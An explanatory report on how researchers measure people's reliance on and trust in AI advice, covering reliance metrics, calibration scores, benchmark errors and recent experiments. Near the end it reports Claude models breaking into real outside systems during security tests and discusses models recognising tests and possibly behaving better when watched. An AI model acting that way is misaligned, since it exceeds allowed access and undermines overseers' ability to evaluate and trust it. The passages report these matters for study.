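Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour, then sees a program's answer and can change their own. The doctor's first answer and the program's answer are both right on 60 scans and both wrong on 10. On 20 scans only the program is right, and the doctor switches to the right answer on 12 of them. On the other 10 only the doctor is right, and the doctor keeps the right answer on 5. The doctor never changes an answer that the program agrees with.

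| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 87 ÷ 100 = 87% |
| Switch fraction | answers changed to match the AI's ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's | 17 ÷ 30 = 57% |
| Over-reliance | final answers that follow wrong advice ÷ cases where the AI was wrong | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| Under-reliance | final answers that reject right advice ÷ cases where the AI was right | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |
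| Relative AI reliance | changes to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 |

The doctor's final answer matched the program's on 87 scans. The two agreed from the start on 70 of these. On 12, the doctor switched from a wrong answer to the program's right one, and on 5, from a right answer to the program's wrong one. The 15 errors counted as over-reliance are those 5 plus the 10 scans that both got wrong from the start.

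The measures differ so much because most of them include cases where the advice changed nothing. Agreement is high mainly because the doctor and the program are both fairly accurate, so they often give the same answer. Over-reliance is high largely because in 10 of the 15 cases it counts, the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The program failed to prevent those errors but did not cause them. Wrong advice could have misled the doctor on 10 other scans, and it did so on 5 of them, or 50%.

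Under-reliance looks low for a similar reason. The program was right on 80 scans, and on 60 of those the doctor had already given the right answer and had no reason to reject the advice. On the other 20, the doctor would have had to change their answer to follow the advice, and refused 8 times, or 40%.

Comparing this doctor with three imaginary colleagues who start from the same first answers makes the problem clearer.

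| Measure | Example doctor | Ignores all advice | Accepts all advice | Resolves every disagreement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 87% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| Switch fraction | 57% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The doctor who ignores the program and the one who resolves every disagreement correctly have the same over-reliance rate. The example doctor and the ideal one score almost the same on agreement. The two relative measures distinguish all four doctors because they count only cases where the doctor and the program initially disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) limits the measures to these cases because the others do not clearly show reliance.

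Researchers need to report the two relative measures together, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes, because someone who accepts all advice gets a perfect score on one and zero on the other. Together they also show how well a person tells good advice from bad. The example doctor followed the program in 60% of the disagreements where it was right and 50% of those where it was wrong, which is only slightly better than chance.

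One of the two measures can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. This suggests people became more willing to follow the AI rather than better at judging it. A combined score can hide this difference between the measures. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people did not override wrong advice more often (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). If an AI system is usually right, a combined score will rise whenever people follow it more.

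The relative measures also have weaknesses. Only 10 of the 100 scans count towards relative self-reliance. In a shorter experiment, a participant with two such scans could only score 0, 0.5 or 1, and a participant with none would have no score. The cases that count also depend on each person's mistakes, so the measures score strong and weak participants on different cases.

When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

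weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If the doctor first measures a tumour at 20 mm, the program suggests 30 mm and the doctor settles on 26 mm, the weight is 6/10 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. The weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was right or on the direction of the change, so a doctor who moved away from the advice, to 14 mm, would also score 0.6.

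Published definitions vary, so readers need to check them before comparing studies. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice, which would turn 0.6 into 1.67. It also defines over-reliance as the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. For the example doctor, this gives 5 ÷ 30, or 17%, instead of 75%.

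### Three views of appropriate reliance

These differences partly reflect a disagreement about what makes reliance appropriate. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. They classified ten as taking the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

The traditional view compares the final answer with the advice. People should end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, whatever they thought at first. Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view and the two relative measures in 2023. They define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on that judgement.

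*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) starts from technological dominance, the influence an AI system can have on human judgement. It separates a harmful part, automation bias, from a beneficial part, algorithm appreciation. The table below applies the three views to the example doctor.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Scans | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
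|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 5 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
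| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

In the dominance view, "over-reliance" confusingly includes changing one's mind to follow good advice. The 12 scans that the doctor corrected therefore count as "beneficial over-reliance".

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, compare harmful and beneficial influence using ratios of odds. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. A ratio above 1 means the harmful outcome is more common than the beneficial one. For automation bias, they divide the odds that wrong advice misleads the person by the odds that the person resists it. The example doctor was misled 5 times and resisted 5 times, so the ratio is 1. For self-anchoring,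 the tendency to stick to one's first answer, they divide the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice by the odds of correcting it. The example doctor's ratio is (8/92) ÷ (12/88), or about 0.64.

They applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but in the study of MRI scans the self-anchoring ratio was 6.94, meaning that clinicians kept wrong first answers far more often than they corrected them after receiving correct advice. An agreement rate could not have shown this.

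These ratios contain much the same information as the relative measures. The example doctor's relative AI reliance of 0.6 means that 0.4 of the possible corrections did not happen. Dividing 0.4 by 0.6 gives 0.67, close to the self-anchoring ratio of 0.64. The dominance view differs more in how it treats agreement, because Campagner and colleagues count a change in a person's confidence as influence even if the answer stays the same. This matters for the 10 scans that both the doctor and the program got wrong, which the relative measures leave out. If the program confirms a mistaken finding, the doctor may skip a second look that would have caught the error.

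The best measure depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how many of the program's errors reach patients needs the traditional figure of 15 out of 20, but it needs the relative measures to find out whether its doctors can recognise bad advice.

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, most of them crowd workers recruited online. Tasks included classifying birds and completing mazes. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Novices often lack the knowledge to recognise wrong advice, and they lose little by accepting it, so their scores may be a poor guide to how doctors would use a diagnostic program. The measures also assume that there is a known right answer and that people either accept or reject the advice, and neither assumption holds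 when a chatbot makes suggestions about a family dispute.

### Do people who trust a system more rely on it more?

Many researchers have used reliance as a measure of trust, which makes sense only if the two are closely linked. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation between them across people was quite low. They use "dependence" to mean reliance in a broad sense, including switching an automated system on.

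A dissertation on the same question, Patton (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance from ten papers. Their average is 0.15, so differences in trust can account for about 2% of the variation in reliance (0.15 squared). The dissertation's discussion gives the average as 0.13, and weighting the listed values by the number of participants gives about 0.16, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact method.

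Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people and the lowest from one with 18, so chance probably explains much of the spread. But one study with 360 participants found correlations of 0.30 and 0.09 for two degrees of automation, which suggests that the correlation also depends on the system.

Recent studies of AI show a similarly uneven link between trust and reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance only weakly, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.43 between trust and following the AI's recommendation across all participants. Yet the correlation was negative, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of the three explanation conditions that it reports separately.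 A pooled correlation can be positive despite this if the groups that trust the AI more on average also follow it more. It would then be little evidence of whether a trusting person relies on the AI more than a sceptical person who sees the same display.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found a person's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. The paper instead compares the trust a person reports after one problem with whether they accept the AI's answer the next time they disagree with it. This is a fairer test than a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, because answers given then may reflect the decisions people have just made.

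Trust and reliance are more closely linked when researchers change the system. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised both, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. That ratio depends on how researchers put the two measures on a common scale, because one is a rating and the other is a share of decisions.

This result can occur even when trust and reliance are only weakly correlated across people. Suppose an improvement in the diagnostic program raises every doctor's trust by one point and makes every doctor accept 10% more of its findings. Average trust and average reliance then rise together, but the most trusting doctor may not be the one who accepts the most findings.

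Holland and colleagues found that people's reliance on an automated aid changed while their trust in it did not. Participants in their experiment judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, received the aid's recommendation, and answered again. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten images, participants moved a slider to indicate whether they could trust the aid. The analysis covered 80 people.

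Participants' average trust did not change significantly in either group. Their switch fraction rose slightly in the group whose aid improved and fell slightly in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between the groups was.

The switch fraction could rise as the aid becomes more reliable even if people don't notice the improvement. When a highly reliable aid disagrees with someone, that person is usually wrong. If people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, they will switch more often when the aid is reliable, even if their opinion of it stays the same.

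### Poor questionnaires or two different things?

The weak link could mean that trust questionnaires are bad, or that trust and reliance are different things. Error in the questionnaires certainly lowers the correlation. A standard formula estimates by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the trust measure × consistency of the reliance measure)

Consistency here ranges from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error). If both measures had a consistency of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of 0.21. Even at a consistency of 0.5, where half the variation in each measure is error, the true correlation would be only 0.30. Random error therefore cannot, on average, be masking a strong correlation.

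A questionnaire can also be consistent but measure the wrong thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that trust scales for automation do not all measure the same thing, so some may be more closely related to reliance than others. Most scales measure trust in a system as a whole, but people decide case by case whether to rely on it. Measuring trust in each function separately would probably strengthen the link between trust scores and reliance.

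The measures of behaviour are also partly to blame. Several correlations in Patton's list use agreement with the automation to measure reliance. In the example of the 100 scans, 70 of the 87 agreements existed before the doctor saw any advice. Those 70 depend on the skill of the doctor and the program, not on trust.

Better measures would probably raise the correlation, but it would probably remain well short of 1, because reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study in which people compared faces with the help of an algorithm, subtracted each person's self-confidence from their trust. The difference had a correlation of 0.32 with how much the algorithm improved that person's accuracy.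 An experienced radiologist and a student who trust a program equally may therefore rely on it very differently.

Harder problems can lower people's trust in an automated aid while increasing their reliance on it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that trust may fall because the aid makes more visible errors on these problems, while reliance may rise because people also find them harder themselves.

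The experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how much people's stated reliance can differ from their decisions. Participants whose assistant had been consistently wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% had just adopted its answer to the last question. Some may have lowered their rating because they learned, just before giving it, that the assistant had been wrong again. But they had already seen it proved wrong four times before that question, and most still followed it when they had little idea of the answer themselves.

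The evidence therefore favours the view that trust and reliance are different things, both measured imperfectly. Patton suggests that where people look may be a better behavioural sign of trust than whether they follow advice, since people who trust a system more check it less. The average correlation between trust and checking was −0.31, but it comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants.

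Measuring only reliance would also miss some of the harms of distrust. Patton describes operators who are too busy to work without an automated system but do not trust it. They may use it as often as colleagues who do trust it, while suffering more stress and checking it so often that their other work gets worse.

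## Comparing trust with a system's actual reliability

To judge whether someone trusts an AI system too much, researchers need the person's estimate of its reliability, a measurement of its actual reliability, and a common scale for comparing the two. A questionnaire score or a reliance rate alone cannot show this.

### Why a trust score is not a percentage

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed experiments that tried to calibrate people's trust. They included a study only if it measured trust, defined the system's ability and matched the two in some way. Their searches returned more than 1,000 papers, of which 96 met these and other criteria. An experiment that only showed explanations raise trust did not qualify, because nobody can tell whether trust should have risen unless they know how good the system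 was.

The survey accepted quite loose ways of matching trust to reliability, such as assuming that people should trust a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. This tests whether trust moves in the right direction, but not whether its level is right. Suppose a doctor gives a trust score of 6 to a program that is right on 95% of scans and 5 to one that is right on 60%. The order is correct, but the doctor may still trust the second program far too much.

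Judging whether the level of trust is right is harder, because the points on a rating scale do not stand for frequencies. One doctor may give a 5 out of 7 to a program they expect to be right 95% of the time, because a missed tumour is so serious. Another may give a 5 to a program they expect to be right 60% of the time, because they check every finding anyway. Converting the scores to percentages does not solve this. If doctors give an average score of 5 to a program that is right on 71% of scans, the score is 71% when divided by 7, but 67% when measured from the bottom of the scale, which starts at 1. Neither percentage means much as a measure of how accurate the doctors think the program is.

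Asking people to state a probability avoids this problem. If a doctor gives each of 100 of the program's findings a 71% chance of being right, and that trust matches the program's reliability, about 71 should be right, which researchers can check by counting. The method works only for questions with a known right answer, which some decisions lack, and it measures only trust in the program's competence.

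### A running gap between trust and trustworthiness

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tracks calibration during a conversation. At each step *t* it calculates a signed gap:

Δ*ₜ* = *Hₜ* − *Mₜ*

*H* is an estimate of the person's trust and *M* is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1. Trust counts as calibrated if *H* is within a threshold of *M*, as over-trust if *H* is above that range, and as under-trust if *H* is below it. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring. If *M* were 0.80 in a legal task, any *H* from 0.74 to 0.86 would count as calibrated.

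*H* starts as the average of a person's seven-point questionnaire answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After each chatbot response, the software updates *H* using the person's decision to accept or reject the response, along with ratings of the response's reliability and predictability, the person's self-confidence and how critical the task is. The decision carries about 85% of the weight in this update, so *H* soon reflects reliance more than trust, and the two are often only weakly linked.

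*M* starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It changes only when a hidden observer records a positive or negative event, such as a flaw the observer deliberately introduced, and rates its severity. A formula for combining conflicting evidence turns these records into a number. *M* therefore depends on the observer's judgement rather than on a count of right and wrong responses.

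Fifteen people used the chatbot, for 144 recorded steps in total. All 15 sessions started in under-trust, although participants rated their intention to trust the chatbot at 5.0 out of 7 on average. Their starting *H* averaged 0.658, and the average starting gap was −0.267. To count as calibrated at the start of a legal task, a participant would have needed an average answer of about 6.2 out of 7. The under-trust therefore resulted from comparing a rescaled questionnaire with a test score. The software also failed to reverse-score the items on privacy concern and risk aversion, so these concerns raised participants' starting trust scores instead of lowering them.

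Timing distorted the later gaps. In one legal session, the gap reached +0.384 when the observer introduced a flaw and *M* fell to 0.492, but the participant had not yet seen the flawed response. After they saw and rated it, the gap fell to +0.158.

The thresholds also did not work as intended. Ding and colleagues set the lowest one for legal tasks, where the risk was greatest, so that the chatbot would react most readily there. But the gaps in legal tasks were smaller, so they exceeded the threshold on 64% of steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in financial tasks. The team acknowledges that nobody has shown *H* and *M* to be comparable, and suggests that future versions use the evidence behind each number instead of the difference between them. A signed gap can still distinguish over-trust from under-trust, but only if both numbers refer to the same thing.

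### Calibration curves, discrimination and the Brier score

A calibration curve compares how likely a person thought an AI's answers were to be right with how often they were right. Researchers group the answers by the probability the person gave them, then plot the share of right answers in each group against the average stated probability. If the person is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the person overestimated the AI's accuracy.

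The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the distance from the diagonal:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average stated chance − share right|)

An ECE of 0 is perfect. Because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, it cannot distinguish over-trust from under-trust.

Even perfect calibration can be of little use. Suppose an AI is right on 45 of 50 routine questions and 25 of 50 difficult ones, and a person says that every answer has a 70% chance of being right. The AI is right 70% of the time overall, so the average gap is zero and the calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal. But because the person gives every answer the same estimate, the estimates don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

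Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also reflect discrimination, but in people's decisions rather than their estimates.

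The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. For *N* answers,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × sum of (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated chance that an answer is right, and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The person who always says 70% scores 0.09 on each of the 70 right answers and 0.49 on each of the 30 wrong ones, an average of 0.21. The table compares this person with three others who see the same 100 answers.

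| Estimate for routine questions (90% right) | Estimate for difficult questions (50% right) | Average gap | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 80% | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 90% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Suppose each person checks any answer they think has less than a 60% chance of being correct. The person who always says 70% checks nothing and misses all 30 errors. The person who says 90% for routine questions and 50% for difficult ones checks the 50 difficult answers, which include 25 of the errors. Someone who reverses those two estimates also has an average gap of zero, but checks the 50 routine answers and catches only 5 errors.

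The person who says 100% and 80% discriminates as well as the one who says 90% and 50%, but has a worse Brier score than the person who cannot discriminate at all. The score does not show why, but statisticians can split it into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the AI's accuracy, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Separation measures how much accuracy varies between the groups the person distinguishes. For estimates of 100% and 80%, the Brier score is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.22. Because uncertainty differs between AIs, Brier scores are a poor way to compare users of different systems. A person who always says 95% about an AI that is right 95% of the time scores 0.05 without being any better at spotting errors.

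### What people could tell from language models' answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues used ECE and AUC to compare people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o on short trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They could not see the model's confidence. The researchers calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers or, for trivia, from the probability it assigned to its answer being true.

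| Model | ECE: model | ECE: people | AUC: model | AUC: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The calibration gap, the amount by which people's ECE exceeded the model's, was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM2 and only 0.02 for GPT-4o. The discrimination gap, the difference in AUC, was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time. People judging GPT-4o were therefore almost as well calibrated as the model but much worse at spotting its errors, which measuring calibration alone would not have shown.

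The size of the calibration gap also depends on the choice of questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment. A participant who correctly expected it to be right on 85% of ordinary trivia questions would have seemed to overestimate its accuracy by 22 percentage points.

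A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. People gave higher estimates when the explanation sounded surer and when it was longer. The extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the estimates people gave when the two matched. The AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and the ECE fell for all three models. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to produce good results on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average across all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with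 ordinary explanations.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to find the right answer even when they suspected that the model was wrong. Getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones may help experts more, since a doctor who doubts a program's finding, for example, can look at the scan again.

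How much people can learn from a model's wording is limited by how well the model's own confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUC, a measure of this separation, is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for models on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least certain answers would also withhold more than half of its right ones.

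### Reliability on which tasks, and for which model?

All these measures treat the system's reliability as known, but it can differ greatly between systems, even on the same questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved 49, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. A physicist who expects "AI" to be right 70% of the time on such problems would underestimate the best agent and overestimate the weakest by 28 points each. A user's well-calibrated trust can therefore become inaccurate as soon as the model changes.

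The score also applies only to well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, current agents are much weaker at choosing interesting problems or changing direction when a problem proves too hard, so 98% accuracy on calculations doesn't justify a physicist placing the same trust in an agent's advice about what to study. Even for calculations, 50 problems are too few to measure the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-6-Astra's success rate would run from about 89% to almost 100%.

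### Wrong answer keys

Researchers measure reliability by comparing a system's answers with an answer key, which can itself be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6-Astra had failed several more problems than it had. When the experts who had supplied those problems rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer was right in every case. As AI systems become stronger, a disagreement with the key is more likely to be due to an error in the key.

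In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. For three of them, the auditors traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to flawed questions, wrong answer keys or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for the answer *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

Correcting such errors can change whether a person appears to over-trust or under-trust a system. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction. Someone who had expected 75% would seem to over-trust the model by about 28 percentage points based on the first score, but under-trust it by about 4 based on the second.

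The corrected score is not necessarily the better reference, however. The auditors cut the number of questions from 202 to 116, while the number the model answered correctly went from the equivalent of about 96 to 91, so the score rose because they removed questions. Removing flawed questions makes sense for measuring a model's knowledge of physics, but real users also ask ambiguous questions, so the higher score may overstate how often the model will help them. On another of the benchmarks, the auditors repaired questions and kept 49 of 50, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, which is much better evidence that the original materials had understated the model's ability.

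For four of the six benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. This saved experts' time, but the auditors could detect correct answers marked wrong but not incorrect answers marked right. Auditing a random sample of all the questions would detect both kinds of error.

### Failures too rare to count

People often need to know whether a system will ever make a disastrous mistake, which an average score cannot tell them. Suppose a diagnostic program misses no large tumours in *n* test scans. If its true failure rate is *p* and the scans are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *p*:

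*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 scans and no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 1%, so a hospital that reads 50,000 such scans a year could see up to 500 misses. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 scans without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it can be to notice every failure. During security tests, the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems because a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The company later discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million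 transcripts and found no others as severe.

Dividing 3 by 481 million transcripts would not give a meaningful upper bound on the rate of further incidents. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, so the transcripts were not independent trials. Most of them probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The scan may also have missed incidents, since Claude reviewed only the transcripts that a filter had flagged for signs of internet access.

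### Experts who disagree about the evidence

For the most serious risks, there may be no failures to count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the chance that its models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It argues that the risk is low, partly because it considers severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind "very unlikely". It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, even a long series of good results would be weak evidence of how they behave in use.

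METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its reasoning but not the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

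METR had much more access for a second review, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high. Even with more access, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read the confidential evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust these models without it.

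## How well people's trust matches current AI systems

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that people relied on AI systems both too much and too little. People often accepted wrong answers that they could not easily check, while doctors and other experts often rejected answers that would have corrected their own mistakes. Most attempts to improve calibration changed how much people relied on the AI overall, or what they said about it, but did little to help them recognise its errors.

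### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Every participant received the same six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some also had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

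The researchers chose details so minor that they rarely appear in the online text models learn from, and the model got almost all of them wrong. Participants questioned the model live in the first experiment, but in the others they saw answers it had given earlier. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for answering "I don't know."

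| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live advice on request (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Stored advice on request (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| With confidence ratings (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| With payment reminders (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
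| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. Across the last three experiments, unpaid participants with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The participants with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right alone.

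One experiment also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it, while accuracy was 28% and 10%. The rough calibration gap, confidence minus accuracy, was therefore about 2 percentage points without AI and 66 with it. Among paid participants, average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

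Payment helped in part. In the same experiment, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants, and the share of right answers among people with AI rose from 10% to 17%. When the researchers reminded participants of the payment at every question, "I don't know" answers also became more common, but they were still far rarer than among people without AI.

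Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that. Under the payment rule, people gain on average by answering whenever their chance of being right is above 50%, and a person who is 74% confident expects to gain almost 5 cents per question. So most participants were right to answer, given their mistaken belief that the advice was good.

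The experiments therefore show how people respond to an AI system's errors, not how often they over-trust AI in ordinary use. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the questions correctly, but all failed on the hardest one. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI's advice is usually right.

### The effect of conversation

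People may accept wrong answers partly because of how chatbots present them. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 477 people, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each participant sent one prompt to what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the assistant's claims more credible when its style was highly conversational.

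The experiment shows that a conversational style can raise trust in errors, but because all participants received false information, it doesn't show whether the style also affects people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Jones and colleagues have evidence on both. In their third experiment, some of the 420 students discussed each question with an AI assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint with its answer. The last question was one the participant had answered correctly with high confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of those who talked with it and 17% of those who saw only the hint.

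Conversation also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, at least on questions where they were confident. Among participants who received no feedback, assistants that disagreed with them on the earlier questions persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 48% when arguing for the wrong one. With bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. An argument seems to give people something to check against what they already know. In the first two experiments, where participants were unsure about the last question, assistants were no more persuasive when they were right than when they were wrong.

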